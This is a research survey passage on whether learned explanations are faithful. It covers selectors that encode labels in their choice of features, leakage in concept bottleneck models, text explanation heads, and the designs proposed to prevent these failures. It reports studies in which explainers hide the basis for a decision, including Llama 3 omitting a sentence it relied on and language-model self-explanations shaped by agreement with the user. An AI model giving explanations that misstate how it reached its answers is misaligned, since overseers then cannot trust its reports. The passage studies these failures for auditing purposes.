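Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give one definition that covers signals as different as a pixel's location, a set of features and a missing temperature. They start by dividing an explanation into two parts, the values of the selected features and the fact that the selector chose those features.

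Let e(x) be the mask that the selector outputs for input x. Let v be one particular mask, and let x_v be the values of the features that v keeps. Let E_v be 1 if e(x) = v, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is *encoding* if, for explanations that occur with a probability above zero,

y is not independent of E_v, given x_v = a.

In words, someone who already knows the values can learn more about the label from the fact that the selector chose to show them. Puli and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to two conditions holding together:

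P(E_v = 1 | x_v = a) < 1

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 0).

The first condition means that the shown values don't determine which mask the selector chose. The second means that the choice of mask changes the probability of the label. The probabilities can describe real data or, if the aim is to explain a model, the labels that the model assigns.

One of their examples has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. When x₃ is 1, the label y equals x₁ with a probability of 0.9. When x₃ is 0, y equals x₂ with a probability of 0.9. The selector shows x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second, and never shows x₃. These are the four equally likely cases in which x₁ is 1:

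| x₂ | x₃ | Feature shown | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | x₁ | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | x₂ | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ | 0.9 |

Someone who knows only that x₁ is 1 should put the chance that y is 1 at 0.7, the average of the last column. Someone who also knows that the selector chose to show x₁ can rule out the bottom two rows and raise the figure to 0.9. If the selector had shown x₂, the figure would be 0.5, the average of those two rows. Because 0.9 and 0.5 differ, the selector's choice gives information about y beyond the value of x₁, so the explanation encodes.

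Showing x₃ as well removes the code. If the selector shows x₁ and x₃ in the first case, and x₂ and x₃ in the second, then a reader who sees that x₃ is 1 already knows which pair the selector chose. The choice adds no information, and the 0.9 follows from the displayed values.

By the same reasoning, an explanation that doesn't encode shows the reader every informative input used to make it. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". Suppose the selector relied on a hidden input that provides information about the label beyond what the shown values provide. The selector's choice would then carry some of that extra information, so the explanation would be encoding. A hidden input can still influence the choice if it is unrelated to the label, such as a random number.

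This definition rules out hidden messages, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is complete. For example, a selector that always shows x₁ doesn't encode, because its choice never varies, but it leaves out x₂ and x₃.

It does catch codes that look like sensible explanations. Puli and colleagues imagine a film review that calls the reviewer's day "terrible" and the movie "not great". The selector could base its prediction on "not great" but show the user "terrible", because that word predicts bad ratings more reliably across all the reviews. The user would see a negative word next to a negative rating, although the word describes the reviewer's day. Zheng and colleagues' disguised three-word selector works in much the same way.

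Encoding doesn't depend on joint training, although joint training adds a predictor that can learn the code. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a general-purpose language model with no predictor trained alongside it, to classify short reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie. A second sentence either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the two adjectives. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that actually applied to the movie and left out the second sentence, which corresponds to x₃ in the table.

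### What ordinary training finds

A lemma about the optimum describes the best possible pair, but training may stop far short of it. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their theorem, a model may settle on a mediocre solution and never discover the code. The word-counting selector and the table above are constructions too. They show what the objective would reward, but only experiments with ordinary training can show what models learn.

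The clearest experiments use artificial data, because the researchers know which features matter. Jethani and colleagues generated inputs with eleven random features, where the sign of feature 11 decided which of two formulas set the label. They trained L2X and INVASE on this data, along with BASE-X, a joint model they built for comparison. The L2X and INVASE papers had used the same kind of data to test their methods. A correct explanation would include feature 11 every time. The table shows how often each model selected it, as a percentage of inputs.

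| Features used by the two formulas | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 or 3–6 | 24.3 | 41.1 | 35.0 |
| 1–2 or 7–10 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 24.5 |
| 3–6 or 7–10 | 61.5 | 37.6 | 27.2 |

From Lemma 2, we would expect feature 11 never to be selected. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's remaining selections of it to incomplete training. L2X must select a fixed number of features, so when that number is large enough, it gains nothing by leaving feature 11 out. The objection is right that training didn't reach the optimum, but in eight of the nine cases it went far enough to drop the deciding feature more often than not. These omissions were hard to detect from accuracy. INVASE scored 71.3%, 71.4% and 80.6% on the three datasets, about the same as REAL-X, which trains its predictor separately and selected feature 11 every time.

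Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test with 20 runs on each dataset. INVASE selected feature 11, the switch feature, for about 51% of inputs, and L2X selected it for about 58%. Feature 11 is negative half the time, so a code that selects it only on one side of zero would select it for 50% of inputs. They then added feature 11 to INVASE's selections wherever it was missing. This raised the share of relevant features selected from between 83% and 90% to at least 99.8%, so almost everything INVASE had missed was feature 11. A model that had trained badly would probably have missed other features too.

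When Ellinson and colleagues made the features slightly correlated, INVASE selected feature 11 for only about 6% of inputs, which is close to the total omission described in Lemma 2. They ran each dataset once, and INVASE's results can vary a lot between runs.

The one-pixel result also comes from ordinary training, since nobody designed the code that L2X learned. But the researchers imposed the one-pixel limit, so the model could be accurate only by using a code. The result shows how readily training finds one in that situation. BASE-X had no fixed limit, only a penalty for each pixel, and it still marked some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none. INVASE did not do this on these images. It selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor training on inputs with so many features.

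Evidence from text is less direct because nobody knows exactly which words a model should select. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with Lei and colleagues' design on beer reviews. In one example, which they say they cherry-picked, the model rated a beer's appearance as positive and selected only a full stop as the reason.

They explain how this can happen even when full stops have no connection with the ratings. Early in training, the selector may happen to keep full stops slightly more often in positive reviews. The predictor sees only the selected text, where full stops now go with positive ratings, so it learns the connection. From then on, keeping full stops in positive reviews lowers the loss, so the selector does this more often. This is encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense, since the information about the rating lies in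 the selector's choice and not in the full stop itself.

Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor picks up such patterns. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review, without rewarding accuracy, and then trained a predictor on the fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real opinion. The first predictor's accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidental features of the training fragments. A random selection can't encode an answer, so the experiment demonstrates only the first half of the process, in which the predictor learns to rely on meaningless text.

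A further test gives stronger evidence of a code. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker network to pick fragments of negative reviews that the predictor would rate as positive, and the reverse. The attacker succeeded very often against the ordinary model. Some of those fragments may have contained genuine praise, since a negative review can still praise something. But when the predictor also learned to treat the attacker's fragments as uninformative, the attacker's success fell to about 50%, and accuracy on beer reviews mostly rose. These results would be surprising if most of the fragments had expressed real opinions.

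Models that select whole sentences have similar trouble. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) trained a model to select one sentence from each review. Training often settled on poor selections, so they ran it three times and kept the version with the lowest prediction loss on held-out reviews. A poor selection doesn't necessarily encode the answer. Picking the first sentence only for positive reviews would reveal the label, but always picking it would not.

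*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still lists selectors that encode the class among the known problems of joint training. A selector can do this, for example, by choosing a certain kind of word. The paper also notes that the selector's training signal is weak, so a strong penalty on the selection can outweigh it and cause a cruder failure, in which the model selects every word or none. A user would notice this failure at once, but not a selector that encodes the class in plausible words.

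*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) traces meaningless selections to the rule that the predictor receives only the selected text, which was meant to guarantee faithfulness. A predictor that also read the full review could learn that full stops appear in good and bad reviews alike, but its answer would then no longer be based only on the selected words.

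## Concept layers, weighted sums and text explanations

A selector can hide an answer in its choice of features because it controls what the predictor receives. Many jointly trained explainers don't select features. Some output concept scores and weights whose weighted sum is the answer, some score named concepts from which the predictor computes the answer, and some write a sentence to accompany the answer. The six-premise argument doesn't mention selection, so it could apply to all of these, but their losses reward different things.

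### Weighted sums

Selected words show what the predictor received but not how it combined them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed a model that shows the combination too. They start from linear regression, where the prediction is a sum of features multiplied by fixed weights. They keep the sum, replace the features with learned concepts, and let the weights vary with the input:

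f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)·h_k(x).

Here hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present in input x, and θᵢ(x) is the weight of that concept for that input. Jointly trained neural networks compute both. The explanation is the list of concept scores and weights. On handwritten digits, for example, one concept strongly supported the model's answer for two images. The training images that scored highest on that concept suggested that it stood for diagonal strokes.

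The products in this explanation add up exactly to the output, whereas LIME's linear formula only approximates it. But everything before the addition is learned. Suppose the model has a single concept, and its score is 1 for every input. Then

f(x) = θ₁(x)·1 = θ₁(x),

and since θ₁ can be any neural network, the whole model is an ordinary black box. If it gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.83, the explanation is that a constant concept has a weight of 0.83, which just repeats the answer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept this. Without further constraints, they write, the model is "surely no more interpretable" than any other deep network.

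Their constraint is a stability penalty. In ordinary linear regression, the weights stay put when the input changes slightly, and the penalty pushes the network to behave the same way near each input. It adds to the loss a multiple of

‖∇f(x) − (θ₁(x)∇h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)∇h_k(x))‖,

where ∇ stands for the rates at which a quantity changes as each input feature changes. The first term is how the output really changes. The part in brackets is how it would change if the weights were fixed. By the product rule of calculus, the difference between them is

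‖h₁(x)∇θ₁(x) + … + h_k(x)∇θ_k(x)‖,

so the penalty is a charge for letting the weights drift. With the single constant concept it equals ‖∇f(x)‖, and a risk score that rises gradually with an applicant's debt would incur it at every step. The model can avoid the charge by moving the variation out of the weight and into the concept, as its designers intended.

The penalty doesn't always exclude the black box, though, because training computes it only at the training examples. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs form two well-separated groups, and the network θ₁ is flat around every cat, flat at a different value around every dog, and steep in the empty region between them. Then θ₁ incurs no penalty, and the model can classify every training photograph correctly even though its only concept is constant.

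The penalty also doesn't limit what a concept can contain. If h₁ is the black box and its weight θ₁ is always 1, the penalty is zero because the weight never varies. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a loss term that rewards concepts from which another network can reconstruct the input, and they encourage the model to use few concepts for each input. A model with ten concepts could still use nine for the reconstruction and one for the answer. A user who looked up the training images that score highest on the answer concept might see a row of sevens and conclude that it detects the shape of a seven, without learning how it does so.

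Changes in the weights can also cancel out. If two concepts always have the same score, then for any function a, weights of a(x) and 1 − a(x) give the same prediction and no penalty. The explanation could then attribute the prediction to the first concept for one applicant and to the second for the next, for no reason. Training the model to learn concepts that overlap less makes this less likely.

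Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found their explanations much more stable than those of LIME and several other methods. Accuracy on digits fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting they tried. But as in the synonym test, a misleading explainer can also be stable. For example, a black-box concept with a permanent weight of 1 is perfectly stable.

### Concept bottlenecks

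Human labels can settle what a concept is supposed to mean. In the design introduced by *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), people choose the concepts and label them in the training data. With g as the network that scores the concepts and f as the predictor, the answer is ŷ = f(g(x)). For an X-ray of a knee, one concept might be bone spurs and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. Engineers can train the two parts in three ways:

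- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concept values.
- *Sequential* training fits g to the concept labels first, then fits f to the scores that g outputs.
- *Joint* training fits both at once, on the label error plus λ times the concept error.

Premise 2 looks weaker here, because the concept error rewards correct statements about bone spurs. But a score that is correct about bone spurs can also contain information about something else, a phenomenon researchers call *leakage*.

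Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain leakage with an animal classifier whose concepts include "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these two concepts can't separate them. But the concept scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, and the concept network can make the fur score slightly higher for cats and the tail score slightly higher for dogs.

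A made-up example shows why joint training rewards this. In it, half the animals are cats, each error is −log of the probability given to the correct value, and λ is 1.

| | Cat (fur, tail) | Dog (fur, tail) | Concept error | Label error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Leakage | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.051 |

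In the first row, the predictor can do no better than chance. In the second, it subtracts the tail score from the fur score and multiplies the difference by a large weight (230 is enough), which gives the right animal a probability of 0.99. The leak raises concept error by 0.02 and lowers label error by 0.68. A user would see correct concepts in both rows, because every score is far above one half.

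Raising λ makes the leak harder to see but may not remove it. A gap of 0.001 between the scores would add about 0.001 to the concept error, and the predictor could compensate with a larger weight. The signal is in the values, unlike in encoding, where it is in the choice of which values to show. The leak also makes corrections risky. If a user correctly sets a dog's fur score to 1, the fur score rises above the tail score and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.91.

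### Joint and sequential training compared

The early evidence came from models with very few concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis from about 36,000 knee X-rays. Each model used one of ten available medical concepts, and they compared it with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The table gives the root mean square error in the grade, with the range over the ten concepts in the first column.

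| | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

One jointly trained concept did nearly as well as all ten, and far better than the true value of the same concept, so its score must have contained information about more than bone spurs. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the joint model has no real bottleneck. They considered the sequential models similar to the ones with true values, although the sequential models had slightly lower error for nine of the ten concepts.

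That small difference may have been leakage too. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training doesn't prevent it. They took handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". A predictor then used those scores to classify each digit as odd or even. The true answer to both concepts was always no, so the true values were useless and guessing would be right half the time, but the predictor was right 69% of the time.

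The concept network never received the odd-or-even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them. The leak arose because the score for "is a four" depends on how closely an image resembles a four, and a nine, for example, is closer than a zero. The scores therefore contain a rough description of the image, which the predictor can use.

Joint training rewards this leak, which otherwise happens by accident. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was positive if at least two were true. They gave a joint model only two of the concepts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A predictor with the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875, the best those values allow. The joint model scored 0.999, so its scores for those two concepts must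 also have carried information about the third. Each of those scores alone predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

Later work turned these demonstrations into measurements. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted scores. H is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the quantities after the bar. In the cat and dog example, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the leaky scores remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

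To estimate the two uncertainties, Makonnen and colleagues train two more classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the true concepts plus the scores. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. This illustrates premise 6, although the method has at least been tested against known leakage.

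*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a simpler check for leakage. It gives the example of a model that classifies people as male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". The check starts with the concepts least related to the label and trains two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the concepts' true values and the other from their predicted scores. If the classifier trained on the scores does better, the scores contain leaked information.

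However, a low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in four designs as the extra information each predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the concept's true value. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain its answer. These figures come from a single run of each model, but the reason for ECBM's low score doesn't depend on the run.

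*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual summary of the trade-off, which is that joint training is often the most accurate and sequential training reduces leakage. But joint training isn't guaranteed to be more accurate. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a design with several predictors that use nested sets of concepts. Trained sequentially, it reached 72.09% accuracy with 16 concepts, compared with 65.84% for an ordinary joint model with the same number. This isn't a clean comparison, because the designs differ in more than training order. The paper also calls its sequential procedure "zero-leakage", which is too strong. Sequential training removes the reward for leaking, but the results Mahinpei and colleagues got with digits show that the scores can still leak.

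### Whether leakage is always bad

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because people can rarely label every concept that matters, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. If "scales" is missing from the list, for example, the model can't reliably identify a reptile from the other concepts.

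Espinosa Zarlenga's main example uses photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 named concepts. A model without deliberate leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model had 500 extra unnamed numbers alongside the concepts and was also trained to answer correctly when the true concept values replaced the predicted ones. It identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the first model's. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points.

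This is good evidence that the leaky model still uses its concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its answers. Five hundred small weights can have a large combined effect, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from something other than the 22 concepts as labelled. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions if the concept list is incomplete. That is true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species. But the purpose of a faithfulness audit is to find out why the model gave its answer, and if the scores contain only the named concepts, those concepts explain the answer whether it is right or wrong.

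His example does suggest a sensible compromise. The 500 extra numbers have a known place in the model, so a designer can tell users that an answer depends only partly on the named concepts. The leak in the cat and dog example has no known place, so a user would mistake the two scores for the whole explanation.

### Sentences written beside the answer

A side head that writes text has even more freedom, because the answer doesn't pass through its output at all. Let s stand for the parameters of the shared layers, a for those of the answer head and t for those of the text head. With β as the weight on the text, the joint loss is

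loss = answer error(s, a) + β · text error(s, t).

The text error measures how far the output is from sentences that people wrote, and it doesn't contain a. Swapping the answer head for another with the same answer error would therefore leave the total loss unchanged, even if the new head relied on completely different information. Some designs also feed the answer into the text head, which helps the sentence fit the answer, but the sentence still doesn't depend on how the answer head reached it.

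Camburu recounts how networks for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned from hospital records in which patients with asthma died less often, because doctors knew they were at higher risk and treated them sooner. Suppose such a network also had a text head trained on doctors' written reasons. No doctor would write that a patient is safe because of asthma, so the head would learn to write about age and breathing instead. The network could then rate an asthmatic patient as low risk because of the asthma, while the text head produced a sentence about the patient's youth and normal breathing. That sentence would be fluent and match what doctors write, but it would hide the network's reliance on asthma, which is what a doctor most needs to know.

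Camburu built a large dataset for training and testing such models by adding about 570,000 explanations written by people to the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. The task in that dataset is to decide how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the first implies the second. One person explained that "A woman is walking her dog in the park" implies "A person is in the park" because a woman is a person and walking in the park means being in it.

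Camburu then looked for contradictions by searching for inputs that make a model output a chosen sentence that conflicts with an explanation it has already given. For instance, a model might explain one answer with "there is a dog in the image" and another with "there is no dog in the image", even though the image is the same. A leading model at the time produced a significant number of such pairs. Camburu suggests that either the explanations don't describe how the model decides, or they do and the model decides badly.

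An auditor would want to know which, but can't tell from the contradiction alone. The check still has a practical advantage over most others because anyone can recognise the contradiction by reading two sentences, whatever program found it. Passing the check means less than failing it, because a text head that wrote the same stock sentence for every "yes" answer would never contradict itself.

Large language models have mostly replaced separate text heads, so a single network now produces both the answer and the explanation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call such self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful. Among other reasons for doubt, they note that asking for an explanation may change the decision it is supposed to explain, and that a model's tendency to agree with its user can shape the explanation. They also cite research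 in which people found explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

When a typical language model writes an explanation after an answer, the numbers it computed while producing the answer are usually still available to it. Their most basic reason, that the model has no access to the process that produced its answer, therefore goes too far. But training doesn't reward the model for using those numbers to report its computation accurately. Training on human text rewards the kind of explanation a person would write, and training on users' ratings rewards the kind that people like.

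Herrewijnen and colleagues add that similarity to human explanations isn't a good test of plausibility, let alone faithfulness. People explain the same decision in different ways, especially on subjective questions such as whether a post is hate speech, so one reference explanation can't represent all the reasonable ones.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people act well. A doctor could treat the text as an argument for a diagnosis and check it against the patient's records. The text could then be useful even if it had nothing to do with how the model chose the diagnosis, because the doctor is checking the diagnosis, not the model. Yet they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right for a developer who wants to fix the model or a regulator who wants to know whether it discriminates, but not for a doctor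 who can check the records.

### Which premises hold for each design

| Premise | Weighted sum | Concept bottleneck | Text beside the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The explainer is learned | Yes, though the final addition is plain arithmetic | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Training does not reward faithfulness | Partly: the penalty rewards steady weights | Mostly: the concept error rewards correct concepts, even if they leak | Yes |
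| 3. An unfaithful explainer can score as well | Yes, if a concept contains the black box | Yes, and under joint training a leaky one can score better | Yes |
| 4 and 5. A good score is not enough, so the explainer needs another check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. That check is often learned too | Less often: an auditor can set a weight to zero and see what changes | Often, as with Makonnen and colleagues' classifiers | Sometimes: a reader can spot a contradiction |

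These designs weaken premise 2, but it matters less than premise 3. Even if a loss rewards part of what makes an explanation faithful, a misleading explainer can still minimize it. The same-audit claim therefore applies to all three designs, and most strongly to a text head, whose loss contains nothing about how the model reached its answer. The regress claim has less support, because several of these checks need only arithmetic or a careful reader.

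## Reply: constrain the architecture or the training

Designers can answer the regress argument by building a system that can't hide its answer in its explanation. A user can then trust the explanation because of how the system was built, without another instrument to check each output. Some designs change what the predictor learns from, and others add an adversary to the training. All of them rule out some failures, but nearly all leave a learned part that the user must take on trust.

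### Training the predictor on random selections

The word-counting code needs a predictor that trains on the selector's output. Jethani and colleagues removed that condition in a design called REAL-X. Its predictor trains on inputs from which chance, not the selector, has removed features. The predictor's training lowers the average of

error(y, pred(x ⊙ r)), where each rⱼ is 1 or 0 with probability ½,

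while the selector's training lowers the usual loss, including the charge for each selected feature, without changing the predictor. An engineer can finish the predictor first or update both parts in the same loop. Jethani and colleagues used the loop and found that the other order worked about as well. In both cases the selector's choices never enter the predictor's training. A random mask carries no information about the label, so nothing rewards the predictor for connecting one kept word with praise and two with criticism.

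On the artificial data with eleven features, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature and found 93.5% to 98.4% of all relevant features. The three joint models found between 75.6% and 86.3%. But REAL-X also made more false selections than most of them. On one dataset, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

On handwritten digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, four percentage points below a model that sees the whole image. EVAL-X, the separately trained evaluator, classified 86.7% of the digits correctly from the pixels REAL-X selected, but only between 11.4% and 56.9% from the pixels the joint models selected. EVAL-X is trained in the same way as REAL-X's own predictor, which favours REAL-X a little but can hardly explain so large a gap.

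The third test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. Two radiologists looked at 50 of them and ranked the four models' selections by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the joint models ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This ranking measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but it still counts against the joint models, which were right at least 73% of the time using regions the radiologists found much less informative.

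Ellinson and colleagues point out that REAL-X's predictor has a hard task because it must handle every possible subset of the features. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, and the 784 pixels of a digit image have 2⁷⁸⁴. The random masks also differ greatly from the selector's. They keep 392 pixels on average and almost always between 350 and 434, whereas a selector trained to be sparse might keep 20. The predictor's output on such a sparse image may be arbitrary, and training pushes the selector toward exactly those masks that happen to produce the right answer.

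A perfect predictor wouldn't solve the whole problem either. Suppose a film review contains the words "gripping" and "tedious". The predictor gives a positive rating a probability of 0.9 from "gripping" alone, 0.1 from "tedious" alone, and 0.5 from both together. The selector infers from the rest of the review that the rating is positive. If it sends the predictor both words, the error is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If it drops "tedious", the error is 0.11. Training therefore rewards the selector for deciding the answer and suppressing the evidence against it. Like the three-word disguise, this encoding needs no private signal between the two parts, and the user still can't see how the selector weighed the review.

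### Filling the gaps with random values

Hide&Seek keeps joint training and changes what the predictor receives. For each feature j, Ellinson and colleagues compute

zⱼ = mⱼ · xⱼ + (1 − mⱼ) · x̂ⱼ,

where mⱼ is the selector's mask value, between 0 and 1, and x̂ⱼ is a random draw from the values that feature j takes in the data. If the temperature is 30°C, the draw is 10°C and the mask value is 0.75, the predictor receives 25°C. If the mask value is 0, it receives 10°C, which looks like any other temperature. Older designs would put a zero there, and the predictor could learn what the zero stands for.

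A fixed marker like that zero makes the code for switch features possible. The code changes the intended selector and predictor so that the selector drops a switch feature whenever its value falls in its most common range, and the predictor treats the marker as a sign of that range. The predictions stay the same, while the penalty for features falls by λ times the probability of that range. For the ice cream shop, with 70% cold days and λ at 0.01, the penalty falls by 0.007.

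Ellinson and colleagues call the rate at which this code hides the feature a lower bound on the achievable misidentification rate. The worst-case rate from leakage could be higher, since other codes might hide the feature more often. The bound is not a forecast for a trained model.

With random replacements, the ice cream code reduces the predictor's accuracy. If the selector hides the temperature on cold days, the predictor instead receives a random temperature that is warm 30% of the time. The predictor then sees warm values on 51% of all days, and 41% of those days are actually cold.

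Ellinson and colleagues go further and argue that leakage is impossible if the predictor's inputs have the same distribution as the real data. For masks made up only of 0s and 1s, they derive a condition for this:

p(x̂_hidden | x_selected) = p(x_hidden | x_selected).

The replacement values must come from cases that match the selected features. If the selected feature is age and a bank customer is 22, the replacement for the customer's hidden income must come from the incomes of 22-year-olds. Multiplying both sides by p(x_selected) gives the distribution of the predictor's inputs on the left and the distribution of the real data on the right.

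In practice Hide&Seek does not meet this condition. Its masks take values between 0 and 1, and it draws each replacement from the feature's overall distribution, ignoring the other features. A 22-year-old could receive a pensioner's income, and a predictor that had learned how age and income are related could detect the replacement. Ellinson and colleagues reply that detecting such replacements is much harder to learn than what a zero means.

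The proof also has a gap. It treats the set of selected features as fixed, although the selector chooses that set by looking at the input. If temperature is the ice cream shop's only feature, a draw from the overall distribution meets the condition. Yet the predictor receives warm values on 51% of days, although only 30% of days are warm, so its inputs don't have the same distribution as the real data. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this dependence for an alternative sampling method they tested, but it also affects their main condition. The case for Hide&Seek therefore rests mostly on experiments.

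Those experiments are encouraging. Over 20 runs on each of the three artificial datasets with a switch feature, the median run selected that feature every time. The selection rate stayed above 99.4% even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, and at most 4% of its selections were irrelevant. In the same test, REAL-X found 88% to 98% of the relevant features, and 4% to 15% of its selections were irrelevant. A typical Hide&Seek run took five seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

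Hide&Seek had more difficulty with real features. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit card customers, whose monthly bills are highly correlated, and generated labels from known formulas with age as the switch. Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant. On one formula without a switch, it found only 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them. Preventing leakage evidently doesn't ensure that a selector picks the right features. It also doesn't remove the incentive to drop "tedious", because a random word in its position is weaker evidence against a positive rating than the word itself.

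### Predicting before selecting

If the trouble is that the selector can decide the answer, a designer can fix the answer before the selector runs. This is the predict-select-verify order that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*:

1. The predictor reads the full text and outputs an answer.
2. The selector picks some of the words.
3. A program runs the predictor on those words alone and accepts them only if the answer is the same.

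The system is as accurate as an ordinary model because an ordinary model produces its answer, and the selector cannot change that answer.

However, the guarantee is only that the selected words are enough, on their own, for the predictor to give the same answer. They may not be all the evidence, or the evidence that mattered. For example, a predictor might rate Jacovi and Goldberg's invented review of a film about Iran as negative because of the word "Iran", but also give a negative rating to "disappointed" on its own. The selection "disappointed" would then pass the check, and the bias would stay hidden. A user who understands the guarantee at least won't conclude that "disappointed" was the cause.

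The check is also easy to pass when there are only two classes, because about half of all fragments would reproduce the original answer even if the predictor's output on fragments were arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg cite an experiment in which a model could make its prediction from a surprisingly small part of the input. To make the output on fragments more meaningful, they train the predictor on randomly highlighted texts as well as full ones, much as REAL-X does, but the user has to trust that this training worked.

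The selector doesn't have to be a learned function. Jacovi and Goldberg replace it with a search that explains why the model chose one class rather than another. In one example, a model classifies a news story about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology, when the right class is business. Given the story without its headline, the model predicts business. A program then tries adding words until the model returns to its original prediction, and finds that any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" is enough. Anyone can follow this procedure, so premise 6 doesn't apply to it. But the search can take a lot of computation, since with 40 words to choose from there are 40 single additions to try, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples.

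### An opponent that reads the unselected words

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, keep the usual order but put a check on what the selector leaves out. They start from a code that keeps only the first word of a text for one class and only the last word for the other. Under such a code, nearly all the real evidence remains in the unselected text. So they add a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector's loss gains the term

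max(error from selected words − error from unselected words + h, 0).

This penalty is zero only if the complement predictor's error exceeds the main predictor's by at least h. If h is 0.5, the main predictor's error is 0.1 and the complement predictor's is 0.2, the penalty is 0.4. The selector can reduce it by moving evidence from the unselected text into the selection.

The opponent made the most difference in a model where an ordinary classifier first predicts a label from the whole review and passes it to the selector. The table shows results on beer reviews when each model kept 10% of the words. Precision is the share of those words that people had marked as relevant to the beer's appearance.

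| Model | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 82.05 | 86.14 |
| The same, with an opponent | 83.45 | 86.54 |
| Selector receives the predicted label | 87.10 | 68.37 |
| The same, with an opponent | 86.16 | 85.67 |

A classifier that read the full reviews scored 87.59. Giving the selector the label raised accuracy almost to that level but made the selections much worse, as one would expect if the selector was passing on the label. Adding the opponent restored the quality of the selections and lowered accuracy by about one point.

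In a harder version of the task, where the reviews contained only sentences about appearance, the opponent reduced the accuracy of predictions from the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%. That is still far above chance, so the unselected words still contained a good deal of evidence. People who read only those words guessed the rating correctly 58% of the time with the opponent, compared with 63.5% with Lei and colleagues' design.

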